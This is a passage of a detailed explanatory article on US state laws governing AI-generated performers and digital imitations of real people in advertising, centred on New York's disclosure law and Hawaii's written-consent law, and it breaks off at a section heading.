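# State laws on AI disclosure and consent in advertising after California's SB 1050

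## How US law treats deceptive advertising, and what AI performers changed

Between December 2025 and October 2026, four US states enacted laws on the use of AI in commercial advertising. New York and California require a label on ads that feature realistic people who do not exist. Hawaii requires advertisers to get a real person's written consent before imitating them by computer, and Pennsylvania requires a label on AI-made material that misleads buyers about the product. All four add to a much older body of law against deceptive advertising, which applies to ads however they are made.

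### The general ban on deception

The central federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces it. The Act does not define "deceptive", so the FTC (1983) set out a working definition in a policy statement, a letter to a congressional committee that summarized decades of its own cases and court rulings. An ad is deceptive if it states or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if that statement or omission is "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

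Because an ad need only be "likely to mislead," the FTC does not have to find a customer whom the ad actually fooled. The reasonable consumer standard means that advertisers are not liable for eccentric readings. In an example the policy statement takes from a 1963 case, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker who sells it under that name has not legally deceived anyone. But if reasonable people could take an ad in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. If an ad targets children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. The FTC also judges the ad as a whole, including pictures and sound, so accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline.

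Materiality is often easy to establish. The FTC presumes it for anything an ad expressly claims, and for information about a product's purpose, safety, effectiveness or cost. Outside those categories, the FTC may need evidence that consumers care, such as a reliable survey, or proof that products with the advertised feature sell for more than those without it.

An advertisement can also deceive by leaving information out. In its advice to businesses, the FTC gives the example of a company that advertises a collection of books without mentioning that they are abridged. But advertisers have no general duty to tell consumers everything they might like to know. According to a footnote to the 1983 statement, an omission is not always deceptive, even if the missing information would have been useful.

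That footnote matters a good deal for AI performers. Suppose an unlabeled ad shows a computer-made woman pouring detergent into a washing machine. Many viewers will wrongly believe she is human. Under Section 5, the FTC would still have to show that this belief bears on the purchase, and a shopper choosing a detergent may not care whether the woman exists. The general law therefore doesn't settle in advance whether such an ad needs a label. Governor Gavin Newsom started from a different premise when he signed California's law. Californians, he said in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026), "deserve to know when the person selling them something isn't a person". On that view, viewers have an interest in knowing this whether or not it affects what they buy.

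Every state also has its own consumer-protection laws that govern the ads running there, according to the FTC. The agency concentrates on national campaigns and usually passes local matters to state, county or city officials. California's laws are typical in their breadth. False or misleading advertising is a misdemeanor there, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 1050* (2026), and a separate unfair-competition law also forbids "unfair, deceptive, untrue, or misleading advertising". Competitors can also sue under the federal Lanham Act.

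Enforcement mostly happens after an ad has started running, since FTC staff do not approve ads in advance. If the FTC wins a case, it can order the advertiser to stop, and it lists a fine of $53,088 per day per ad for breaking such an order. It can also seek refunds for buyers or make the company run corrective ads. An advertising agency may share liability if it helped prepare the ad and knew, or should have known, that the claims were false.

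### Why actors need no label

Advertisers have long hired people to play parts, and the law allows this because viewers understand that they are acting. It requires a label only where viewers could mistake the performance for someone's real experience. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) draw this line by defining an "endorsement" as a message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The guides are the agency's interpretation of Section 5 of the FTC Act and are not binding by themselves, but an advertiser who ignores them risks an enforcement action.

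The guides include two examples of ads that are not endorsements and do not have to disclose that the people in them are performers. In one, two unnamed shoppers in a supermarket discuss how clean a detergent gets their clothes. This is not an endorsement because the scene is obviously fictional. In the other, an announcer whom the public knows only as the company's spokesperson praises a pain remedy. This is not an endorsement because the announcer speaks for the company and claims no personal experience of the drug.

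Suppose a commercial appears to use a hidden camera in a crowded cafeteria, where a spokesperson asks people at breakfast what they honestly think of a new cereal. Viewers may well conclude that these are actual customers, even though nobody gives a name. If they are actors, the FTC expects the ad to disclose that clearly and conspicuously. Captions such as "actor portrayal" and "dramatization" serve this purpose. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach to artificial intelligence advertising* (2026), a comment that the free-market think tank sent to state senators on an earlier draft of the bill, describes the same convention in California. It says the state does not require every ad to disclose that it uses actors, and the captions are meant to correct a false impression that a real customer or client is speaking. The foundation wanted California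 to require its AI label only in the same cases.

To count as "clear and conspicuous," a disclosure must be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. It must appear in whichever part of the ad creates the misleading impression, whether the picture, the sound, or both. Online, viewers should not be able to avoid it. In one example, the FTC considers an influencer's disclosure inadequate when it appears in small white text on a pale background for five seconds.

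A caption saying that the people in an ad are actors does not excuse a false claim about the product. If an ad shows people reporting dramatic weight loss, the advertiser needs evidence that the product works, whether those people are real customers or labelled actors.

Much of this applies to AI without any new statute. Under the guides, if an ad presents an endorser as a user of the product, the endorser must have used it. An ad in which a generated figure says that a shake helped it lose 50 pounds already has a problem under Section 5, because the figure has never used the shake. The detergent woman, however, is the AI equivalent of the supermarket shoppers, and the older convention would leave her unlabelled. New York's and California's laws depart from that convention by treating a generated performer differently from a hired one even when neither pretends to be a customer.

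### How common generated performers are

Advertisers have adopted generative AI quickly, but there are few good figures on their use of AI-generated people. The best recent figures on generative AI come from *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026), released in July by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade group for digital advertising. Nearly two in three buyers of digital video advertising used generative AI to make their ads, up from half in 2025. About a third of their ad material was expected to involve it in 2026, up from a quarter in 2025, and 43% was projected for 2027.

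The first part of the same study, IAB (2026), drew on billing data, market estimates and a survey of people who decide how to spend advertising budgets. The adoption rates are presumably what those people reported about themselves. Their forecasts have run a little high. A year earlier, EMARKETER's *Nearly 40% of video ads will use genAI by 2026, says IAB* (2025) reported an expected share of 39% for 2026. More importantly, IAB counts every use of the technology, so an ad in which software tidied up the background counts the same as one with an AI-generated spokesman. The share of ads with generated people must therefore be smaller than a third, perhaps much smaller.

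The reasons buyers gave in the 2025 survey suggest why a generated performer would appeal to them. The most common was tailoring ads to particular audiences, at 42%, followed by changing the visual style, at 38%. About a third of marketers used the tools for jobs such as adapting an ad to a locality. A company that films a human presenter needs another day in the studio for every new version. With a generated presenter, it can change the age, clothes or language between versions, and a generated voice offers the same freedom on radio and in podcasts.

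Viewers are poor at telling AI images from photographs. In an online test, Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort pictures, 20 at a time, into the two categories. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and improved little on repeated attempts. Pavão had chosen difficult cases, so the result probably understates how well people do with the average AI picture. But the participants knew that some of the images were fake and spent about seven seconds on each looking for signs of it, unlike someone scrolling past an ad.

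### Invented people, imitated people and generated products

"AI in advertising" covers three different problems, and the four states did not all legislate on the same one.

A bank might run a video in which a synthetic performer plays a friendly branch manager explaining a savings account. A synthetic performer is a realistic computer-made human figure that nobody could recognise as any real person. In California, a voice alone can qualify. Greenspoon Marder's *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers a "digital figure, voice, or representation". The bank has copied no one, so it has no one to ask for permission. The remaining question is whether it should disclose to viewers that the manager does not exist.

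If a drinks company uses AI to show a retired tennis champion enjoying its lemonade, it has made a digital replica, a realistic imitation of an identifiable person's face, voice or likeness. Hawaii's statute calls this a "digital imitation". A caption reading "made with AI" would be honest, but it would do little for a champion who hadn't consented to appear in the ad. Many states had rules on the commercial use of a person's name or picture long before generative AI. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), the text of New York's label law, expressly preserves the state's existing rights of this kind.

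An advertisement can also mislead people without a performer, as when a hotel uses an AI picture that shows its swimming pool at twice the real size. Pennsylvania's law uses the term "synthetic content" for material that AI has generated or significantly modified, whether or not a person appears in it. The question here is whether the material is accurate, and of the three this is the closest to traditional advertising law. The FTC already objects to an acne treatment's website that sets truthful customer testimonials beside stock photographs of people with near-perfect skin. The photographs are genuine but deceptive, because they overstate what the treatment did.

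One image can raise more than one of these questions. If the acne company replaced its stock photographs with an invented patient, she would be a synthetic performer, and her flawless skin would also be a claim about the cream. A label saying she is not real would resolve the disclosure question but might leave the claim about the cream in place.

### Why one ad meets every state's law

State advertising law generally depends much more on where people see an ad than on the location of the company's head office or of the computer that generated the performer. According to the lawyer Neumann (2026) in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, New York's label law applies to any ad distributed in the state. A furniture maker in Ohio that buys time on a national television network therefore has to comply with it. The same broadcast also reaches Honolulu, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. A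 company can sometimes send different versions of an online ad to different states, but a network commercial, a magazine page or a video that people share among themselves crosses state lines.

For ordinary deception this caused little trouble, because the state laws resemble one another and an ad that misleads nobody is reasonably safe everywhere. The AI laws have different triggers, the facts that make a duty apply. An honest ad can need a label in New York and none in Pennsylvania. With no federal rule on AI performers to replace the state ones, a national advertiser has to check its work against each. In the order in which they took or will take effect, the four are:

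- **New York**, Senate Bill 8420-A. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 11 December 2025, according to Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”* (2025), and it took effect on 9 June 2026, as ABC News' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026) reported. Duty: disclose conspicuously that an ad contains a synthetic performer.
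- **Hawaii**, Act 247 of 2026. In force since 14 July 2026. Duty: obtain a real person's written consent before using a digital imitation of that person in an ad.
- **Pennsylvania**, Act 99 of 2026. Signed on 22 October 2026, in force from 21 December 2026. Duty: label synthetic content that misleads consumers about the product.
- **California**, Senate Bill 1050 (Chapter 246 of 2026). Signed on 16 September 2026, expected to apply from 1 January 2027. Duty: disclose a synthetic performer who features prominently in an ad.

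## New York: a label whenever an ad shows an invented person

New York's law came first. A business that makes an ad for its goods or services must disclose conspicuously, in the ad, that it contains a synthetic performer, if the business knows that it does. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls the statute notable because the performer's presence triggers the duty, whether or not the ad misleads anyone. The ad with the computer-made woman pouring detergent therefore needs a label in New York, though federal law probably wouldn't require one.

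The legislature put the rule into section 396-b of the General Business Law, which dates from 1965. The original part of the section makes it a misdemeanor for a dealer to advertise goods without making clear that the seller is a dealer. In May 2023, Senator Michael Gianaris introduced a bill to add synthetic performers to the section, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023). He introduced another in January 2025 and replaced it with S.8420 on 9 June. Four days later the Assembly dropped its own version in favor of the Senate's amended text, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *A 8887* (2025). Several provisions changed during this process, and Croke Fairchild warns that some published summaries still describe the earlier wording.

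According to the bill's official justification, synthetic performers and manipulated media used without notice "contribute to a false news narrative" and make it harder to tell fact from fiction. The law firm MSK quotes the passage in *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025). The rule itself covers only advertisements for goods and services, not news.

### Who has to add the label

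The enacted text from the New York State Senate places the duty on any business that sells goods or services and "produces or creates" an ad for them. A sofa maker that shoots its commercials in its own studio is plainly covered. But most large advertisers hire an agency, and lawyers disagree about who has the duty then. Croke Fairchild thinks it rests mainly on the brand, because the agency sells advertising services, not the sofas in the ad. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* interprets "produces or creates" as presumably broad enough to cover agencies too. Davis+Gilbert tells clients that both advertisers and agencies face the penalty.

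Croke Fairchild's reading fits the wording better, but the same wording gives brands their own argument against liability. The last version of the January bill that the New York State Senate printed also covered a business that "directly or indirectly" caused someone else to make or publish an ad. The final text covers only producing and creating. A company that commissions a commercial and approves the result could argue that it did neither. If courts accepted both arguments, nobody would be responsible for labeling an ad made in the most ordinary way. Courts would probably avoid that result, and Loeb & Loeb's *Will There Be a New York Law Requiring Disclosure of AI Use* (2025) assumed that a business commissioning an ad would be liable. In the meantime, Croke Fairchild advises brands and agencies to specify in their contracts who identifies synthetic performers and who labels them.

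The law's geographical reach is also less certain than most guides suggest. The 1965 provision applies to ads placed before the public "in this state", a phrase the new one lacks. Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* and Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* share Neumann's view that the law applies to ads that reach New York, but Croke Fairchild considers the question open. It still recommends treating national campaigns as covered. That is sensible because, as ArentFox Schiff points out, advertisers often cannot keep a social media ad out of a single state, so New York's rule may end up working as a national one.

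### What the advertiser must know

The duty applies only where the business has actual knowledge that the ad contains a synthetic performer. Having reason to know is not enough, although it can be for advertising agencies under federal law. A sofa maker that honestly believes its agency photographed a human model does not have to label the ad, even if a more suspicious client would have asked.

In a large company, it can be hard to decide whose knowledge counts as the business's. Suppose a junior designer downloads a picture from an image library that tags it as AI-generated, and the brand manager who approves the ad never sees the tag. The first print of New York State Senate bill S.8420 covered the designer's knowledge by applying the duty where the business, "or agent or employee thereof," had actual knowledge. Legislators then deleted those words, so an advertiser could argue that they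 meant to exclude what the designer knew. Somebody's knowledge must still count, because a company can know things only through the people who work for it, but the statute doesn't specify whose. Neumann expects particular trouble where several agencies, production studios and AI vendors contribute to one ad.

The rule also gives advertisers a reason not to keep careful records of how they made their ads. Those records may give a company the knowledge that triggers the duty to disclose, while a company that never asks may have no duty. Croke Fairchild recommends keeping the records anyway. Deliberate ignorance looks bad in court, and an advertiser needs evidence of how it made an ad to claim one of the exemptions.

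A company may also learn that the person in its ad is invented after the ad has started running. It would be unwise to keep showing the ad without a label, even though the duty applies to a business that "produces or creates" an ad, which might suggest that only what the business knew at that point matters. Croke Fairchild tells clients to check the ads they are already running before future ones.

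### What counts as a synthetic performer

The statute's definition covers a "digitally created asset" that someone has created, reproduced or modified by computer, using generative AI or "a software algorithm". The asset must be "intended to create the impression" that it is giving a visual or audiovisual performance as a human performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". News reports simplified this definition. ABC News gave it as "digitally-created media that appear as a real person," which is not the statute's wording and omits most of what lawyers now argue about.

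A computer-generated woman modeling coats on a clothing retailer's product page clearly fits most of the law's definition, because she looks human and isn't a real person. The only doubt is whether posing in a coat is a "performance", a word the statute does not define. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* suggests that the term may extend well beyond spokespeople and lead actors, and Croke Fairchild lists generated models in product photography among the uses most likely to need a label.

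Conventional computer graphics probably count as well. Cooley concludes that an artist who builds a digital human with ordinary visual-effects software and no AI can still create a synthetic performer. The text supports this, since "or a software algorithm" would add nothing if the legislature had meant only generative AI. On that reading, a digital stadium crowd needs a label even if it was built with fifteen-year-old software. Neumann doubts that the legislature intended to go so far. In motion capture, where an actor's recorded movements drive a digital figure, the answer may depend on the face. The figure falls outside the definition if viewers can recognize the actor, but it is probably covered if the studio has given it an invented face, even though a human performed every gesture.

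A retouched photograph of a real model is harder to classify because the definition includes assets "modified by computer". Croke Fairchild says routine retouching and color correction will not usually matter, since the model remains recognizable. If editing makes her unrecognizable, the picture may fall within the definition. A retailer that keeps a model's body but replaces her face with a generated one has very likely made her unrecognizable.

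The word "recognizable" is also unclear, because almost nobody who sees a catalog model knows who she is. It could mean that the public can name the model, or that someone who knows her could identify her from the picture. No court has yet adopted either test, but the second makes more sense. Under the first, a lightly retouched picture of an unknown model might need a label while a similarly retouched picture of a film star would not, and the legislature can hardly have wanted that.

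Cartoon animals, mascots and robots need no label. The statute has no exemption for them, but they fall outside its definition because nobody intends them to pass for human performers. Drawn or stylized people may need one. Croke Fairchild points out that the word "realistic" is a useful shorthand but does not appear in the law, and that a stylized digital human can qualify if the advertiser means it to be seen as a person. Because the definition uses the word "intended", a figure that fools no one might still need a label if its makers wanted it to look human.

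The performer need not be prominent either. Mon (2026), *NY “Synthetic Performer” Law Goes into Effect*, lists background crowds first among the questions advertisers were asking just before the law took effect, and the statute does not seem to treat them differently from leading roles. Cooley also thinks that digital extras may count. A generated hand modeling a watch is a less clear case. It gives the impression that a person is wearing the watch, but whether a hand alone is a "human performer" is debatable, and hardly anyone is recognizable from a hand. Croke Fairchild would label the ad as a precaution and tell the client that the statute does not clearly require a label.

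Section 396-b does not cover digital replicas of real people. New York regulates those through its privacy and publicity laws, including one that requires consent to use replicas of dead performers. Governor Hochul strengthened that law on the day she signed the labeling bill.

### What a label has to look like

The statute requires advertisers to "conspicuously disclose" the performer but prescribes no wording, type size, position or length of time on screen. Croke Fairchild suggests following the FTC's "clear and conspicuous" standard, which would rule out a label far from the performer or behind a link. An ad in Spanish should have its label in Spanish.

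The safest wording follows the statute. Croke Fairchild suggests "This advertisement contains one or more synthetic performers generated using artificial intelligence." That sentence is long for a small banner, and few shoppers know the term "synthetic performer". Honigman's *Understanding New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* recommends short, plain phrases such as "AI-generated performer". Where there is room, Croke Fairchild would use both the plain phrase and the statutory term.

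A label that says only "Made with AI" is riskier than any of these. The advertiser must disclose that a synthetic performer is in the ad, and a viewer could easily take "Made with AI" to refer to the scenery. But no wording guarantees compliance until a court or the attorney general gives guidance.

A label also does not make a fake review lawful. Croke Fairchild points out that a separate FTC rule bans fabricated consumer testimonials, so a mattress company that invents a satisfied customer breaks that rule even if a caption identifies her as computer-generated.

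### Ads that need no label

Radio and podcast ads are exempt. The January 2025 bill defined a synthetic performer as giving an "audio, audiovisual, and/or visual" performance, and it had no exemption for radio. The replacement that Gianaris introduced in June dropped "audio" from the definition and added an exemption for audio advertisements. Loeb & Loeb called this a "last-minute amendment". The sponsor's memorandum, according to Croke Fairchild, still described a definition that included audio, apparently because the change was made so quickly.

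A company can therefore replace a human voice actor on the radio with a generated one without disclosing it. Samantha Rothaus, a partner at Davis+Gilbert, objected to this gap, telling Bloomberg Law that "voice-over performers are performers too," as quoted in Net Influencer's *New York AI Disclosure Law Draws First Complaints*. It is less certain whether a commercial with a generated narrator speaking over film of a car is exempt, because it is not an audio ad but shows no performer. Croke Fairchild warns advertisers not to assume that it is.

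The audio exemption may also unintentionally free radio ads from the 1965 rule against dealers posing as private sellers, even though that rule mentions radio stations by name. The exemption removes audio ads from "this section", which, read literally, means all of section 396-b, including the 1965 rule.

Advertisers also need no label where their use of AI "solely involves the language translation of a human performer". Dubbing an actor's speech into Korean clearly qualifies. Many companies now also alter the actor's mouth to match the new words. Croke Fairchild doubts that this qualifies, because it changes the picture as well as the language, and expects advertisers to misapply this exemption more than any other. The danger may be smaller than that suggests, because an ad outside the exemption still needs a label only if it contains a synthetic performer. An actor with an altered mouth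 is normally still recognizable, and so is not a synthetic performer. The exemption matters more when the translation changes the face so much that the actor is no longer recognizable.

The expressive-work exemption covers ads for films, television programs, video games and similar works if the ad's use of the synthetic performer "is consistent with its use in the expressive work". Cooley gives the example of an AI-generated character who appears in both a game and its commercial. That commercial would probably need no label. Loeb & Loeb contrasts this with a synthetic performer who promotes a film without appearing in it. That ad may fall outside the exemption. The exemption also would not cover an insurance company's ad that used the game character to sell policies, because the ad would not be for the game.

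An advertising medium has no duty to label other people's ads. The statute's open-ended list of media includes newspapers, magazines, television, streaming and cable services, billboards and transit ads. The first print of S.8420 would have required a medium that received written notice of an unlabeled synthetic performer to stop running the ad or add the disclosure within five days, or as soon as was technically or practically feasible. It would also have prohibited publishers from removing or altering a label. Both provisions were removed before the legislature passed the bill, so a website that crops the label out of a banner apparently does not violate section 396-b. The protection covers a medium only when it carries an ad, so a streaming service that makes a commercial for its own subscriptions is an advertiser.

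### Penalties and enforcement

A first violation carries a civil penalty of $1,000, and each later one $5,000, but the statute does not define a single violation. Suppose a retailer makes 50 versions of an unlabeled video and shows them on 200 websites for a month. That could be one violation, or 50, or one for every website or every day. Counting by version instead of by campaign would raise the total from $1,000 to $246,000, and counting by placement would raise it much further. Croke Fairchild tells clients that they cannot confidently estimate their exposure in a large campaign. The FTC avoids this problem by fining violations of its orders per day and per ad.

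The wording offers some support for counting violations by the number of ads made, rather than the number of times they are shown. The duty falls on a business that produces or creates an ad, and the disclosure must appear "in such advertisement". A company that makes one video has made one ad, however many people watch it. The January bill also covered anyone who published or circulated an ad, which would have made a count by placement easier to defend. But companies that use AI to tailor ads to small audiences could still face many violations, since each version might count as a separate ad. It is also unclear what makes a violation "subsequent". The higher penalty might apply to the second unlabeled ad in a campaign, or only to an advertiser that has already paid a penalty for a first offense.

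The statute does not specify who enforces it. ArentFox Schiff treats it as settled that the New York attorney general does, and Croke Fairchild expects the attorney general to act under a general power in the state's Executive Law. The statute also has no express private right of action, so a viewer who feels cheated, a competitor that labels its own ads, or an actor who lost a part to a generated figure has no clear way to sue under section 396-b. Their practical option is to complain to the attorney general.

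Net Influencer, relaying Bloomberg Law, reported in early September that the attorney general's office was receiving complaints about unlabeled ads. The report did not give the number of complaints or name the companies involved. The office does not appear to have announced a penalty or lawsuit under the law by early December 2026, though it may be investigating in private. As of 31 August, Croke Fairchild knew of no compliance guidance from the attorney general and no major lawsuit challenging the statute.

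There is more evidence of how companies prepared for the law than of the labels they have shown. On the day it took effect, the president of the New York State Broadcasters Association told the Associated Press that local stations were ready to comply, although the law exempts them when they only carry other companies' commercials. The advertising platform RollWorks tells customers in a help page, *New York*, that they need a disclaimer to run ads with AI-generated people in the state. It suggests the 31-character "Ad Contains Synthetic Performer" and the more playful "No Humans Used (or harmed) in this Ad. AI Generated", among others. It also warns against using 12-point type on a billboard that people will see from a car or train.

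Nobody seems to have counted how many ads now have such labels. This would be difficult because an unlabeled ad with a convincing synthetic performer looks like any other ad. The attorney general has the same problem when relying on complaints. Viewers asked to sort AI images from photographs do barely better than chance, so they are most likely to report the least realistic performers and miss the convincing ones.

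## Hawaii: written consent to imitate a real person

Hawaii's Act 247 forbids anyone to publish a realistic AI imitation of a real person in an advertisement without that person's written permission, and it lets the person sue. For example, a retired tennis champion could sue a drinks company that imitated them this way without permission to sell lemonade. The act doesn't require a label, so an ad with a synthetic performer can run in Hawaii without one, provided it doesn't deceive buyers in some other way. Some published accounts mistakenly describe a labeling requirement because the bill included one until shortly before the legislature passed it.

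Governor Josh Green signed the bill on 14 July 2026, and it took effect the same day. The enacted text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists reasons well beyond advertising, including identity theft, election interference and non-consensual pornography. The ban therefore applies in three situations: when the imitation appears in connection with an ad, when it causes harm, and when someone uses it for fraud, defamation, harassment or another crime. Any one is enough, so the champion doesn't have to show that the lemonade ad harmed him.

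### What counts as an imitation

The Act calls a digital replica a "digital imitation" and defines it as a highly realistic AI-generated depiction, audio or video "derived from or based upon identifying characteristics of an actual, particular individual". The imitation must portray that person's voice, face or likeness in a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person did not perform or appear. A voice alone qualifies, so the Act applies to radio and podcast ads, which New York's label law exempts.

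The words "derived from or based upon" protect advertisers from claims over accidental resemblances. An AI-generated model in a coat ad will probably look like somebody, but that person has a claim only if the maker worked from her features. A prompt that named her or photographs of her that the maker fed into the software would be good evidence of that.

The Act covers only AI-generated imitations. The House's last draft also covered "computer-synthesized" ones, but the Senate removed that term. An effects studio that models the champion's face by hand in ordinary graphics software therefore seems to be outside the Act, although the same software can produce a synthetic performer under New York's law. The Act's definition of AI also contains what looks like a copying error. It closely follows a 2020 federal statute, but refers to systems that "formulate opinions" where the federal text has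 "formulate options". A defendant could argue that a video generator falls outside the definition because it doesn't formulate opinions, though it is hard to imagine a court accepting that.

Still pictures are a more serious problem. Under federal copyright law, an "audiovisual work" is a series of related images, so the drinks company could argue that a single poster of the champion holding a glass falls outside the definition. The champion would reply that the Act lists "depiction" separately from video. The Act also exempts newspapers, magazines and transit advertisements, which would be odd if it covered only sound and film. California avoids the dispute. Its definition of a digital replica includes an "image", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111* (2026).

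It is also unclear whether Hawaii's law covers real footage that an advertiser has altered. Suppose the champion filmed a commercial for one shoe, and the company later uses AI to make him praise another. Hawaii's definition requires a work in which he "did not actually perform or appear", and the company would argue that he did appear. California's definition expressly includes real performances whose fundamental character has been materially altered.

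The imitation must also be "realistic", meaning so lifelike that a reasonable person would believe it authentic. A cartoon of the champion doesn't qualify. A prominent caption such as "This is not really him" probably wouldn't take an ad outside the Act, even though nobody who read it would be fooled, because the definition depends on how lifelike the portrayal is. Earlier drafts used much the same definition and required a label on any "realistic digital imitation" published without consent, so an imitation evidently still counted as realistic with a label on it.

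### Permission in writing

Consent means "express, written permission" from the person or an authorized representative, so a spoken agreement is not enough. The document doesn't have to describe the imitation, limit how long the company may use it, or provide for payment.

Old contracts may cause trouble for that reason. Suppose an actress signed a release in 2015 that let a bank use her image in any form, forever. The bank would say the release is express written permission, and she would answer that she could not have expressly permitted something neither side had in mind. The Act does not settle the point. Such contracts are common, and the California committee quotes the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman as writing that aspiring musicians, actors and models "routinely sign predatory blanket" licenses to get work. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) describes a separate California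 law, AB 2602 of 2024, on whether contracts granting digital-replica rights are enforceable. Under that law, a clause can be unenforceable if it leaves the intended uses vague and the performer had no lawyer or union. Act 247 has no equivalent provision.

### Who is responsible for the ad

The ban applies to anyone who "publishes" an imitation, which includes causing someone else to display or release it. A brand that commissions an ad and pays a television network to show it has very likely published it. New York's label law has no such wording, but in Hawaii both the brand and the agency may be liable. Merely making an imitation is not a breach, so an agency can mock up the champion's ad for a client meeting before anyone approaches him.

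The publisher must also act "knowingly". This should protect a company whose agency passed off a cloned voice as a real recording. It is less clear whether it protects a company that knew about the clone but wrongly believed that the actor had agreed. Two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, asked senators to limit the ban to publishers who knew that consent was missing, in a letter contained in the same file as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). The legislature adopted many of their suggestions but not that one, so an advertiser would be wise to ask for the signed permission instead of relying on its agency's word.

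Newspapers, television stations, streaming services and other advertising media are exempt when they carry other people's content. The exemption seems to apply even if the champion writes to a station to say that the ad is fake. In their letter, CCIA and TechNet accepted that an online service could be liable if it received a detailed notice and failed to act, but the Act contains no notice procedure. The champion would have to seek a court order against the advertiser. A station that imitates him to promote its own programs is not exempt.

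The Act isn't limited to people who live in Hawaii, although the legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to protect residents. A champion who lives in Florida could at least try to sue over an ad shown in Honolulu.

### Parody, news and biography

The Act exempts parody, satire, commentary, criticism, scholarship, and political or educational expression. (A court has struck down Hawaii's separate law on election deepfakes.) It also exempts AI illustrations in news reports and portrayals of people as themselves in documentary, historical or biographical works, even partly fictional ones. Ads for any of these are also exempt if the imitation is relevant to the work's subject. For example, a studio can use an AI imitation of a champion in the trailer for a film about his life, but a lemonade company that sponsors the film cannot use the imitation to sell lemonade without written consent.

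The parody exemption gives advertisers more freedom. In the January bill, it applied only if the parody included a clear disclosure and could not reasonably be expected to deceive anyone. The House later replaced these conditions with a rule that the maker must not intend to deceive, and the enacted text has no conditions. A lemonade company could therefore show the champion losing a match to a lemon and call it parody, even if some viewers thought he had taken part. A court might still decide that an ad is not "a form of parody" just because it contains a joke.

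Fiction has less protection. Drafts of the bill exempted artistic uses, but the attorney general's office objected that "artistic" was subjective and recommended deleting the exemption. The enacted text doesn't mention art. A thriller that invents a career as a spy for the champion is hard to describe as biographical, so a trailer showing him could need his permission.

### What a breach costs

A person whom an advertiser has imitated without permission can ask a court to order the ad's removal. They can also claim up to $25,000 per advertisement or their actual damages, including for emotional distress and injury to reputation. They can claim reasonable attorneys' fees and court costs, and can seek punitive damages if they prove malice.

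The $25,000 is a maximum, and a court may award less. The Act does not define what counts as a single advertisement, so Hawaii has the same counting problem as New York. If every version counts separately, a retailer that makes 50 versions of a video with a cloned celebrity could owe up to $1.25 million, about five times the New York penalty for 50 unlabeled versions.

The statutory cap applies per advertisement, but news reports described it slightly differently. Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that crack down on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that victims can seek up to $25,000 "for each piece of content". Big Island Video News' *New Artificial Intelligence Laws Enacted in Hawaiʻi* (2026) includes a summary from the governor's office with similar wording. A person whom a stranger has humiliated with a deepfake that advertises nothing may have to prove actual damages,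 which is odd given how concerned the law's drafters were about harassment and pornography.

The attorney general can also sue when an imitation involves "broad public interest or widespread harm", but only for injunctions and similar orders. The Act has no fines payable to the state, so enforcement depends mainly on the people whom advertisers imitate.

A person's estate can sue for up to ten years after the death. The Act is not explicit about whether this covers imitations first published after the death or only those published during the person's lifetime. The broader reading seems more natural, since the Act allows a representative to give consent. The ten-year period does not extend the ordinary deadline for suing, so an estate that learns of an ad and waits may lose its claim much sooner.

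### How the labeling duty disappeared

The bill that the Hawaii State Legislature received on 26 January 2026 had two parts. The first was a broader version of the current ban. It covered creating an imitation as well as publishing one, allowed $50,000 per violation in addition to actual damages, and required a label on imitations that reached the public. The second part copied New York's label law almost word for word, including the exemptions and penalties.

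The Hawaii local of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 152-26* (2026). In February, the House's consumer protection committee gave as a reason for acting that unauthorized imitations of performers "threaten their livelihood," according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 689-26* (2026). It also narrowed the ban to publishing. The House's final draft, as printed by the Hawaii State Legislature, still had a labeling duty similar to New York's.

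The bill changed most in the Senate. In March, the trade groups CCIA and TechNet warned of frivolous lawsuits, said they would oppose the bill unless senators amended it, and supplied a marked-up text. The Act uses much of their wording, including the "derived from or based upon" test. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3355*, a Senate committee also halved the cap on damages to $25,000, as the groups had proposed, and limited the label to synthetic performers used in a "materially deceptive manner".

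Because of that phrase, far fewer ads would have needed a label in Hawaii than in New York. The Hawaii State Legislature's last Senate draft required a label only if an ad deceptively presented the performer as a real person with a name or biography and a personal experience of the product, or falsely gave the performer a professional license, degree or similar credential. An ad with an invented doctor recommending a vitamin would have needed a label, but the one with the computer-made woman pouring detergent would not.

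A conference committee, in which members of the two chambers settle their differences, removed both the label for synthetic performers, with its penalties, and the separate label for imitations of real people. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 65-26* (2026) lists these changes without giving reasons. Both chambers passed the resulting bill on 6 May.

### Reports of a law like New York's

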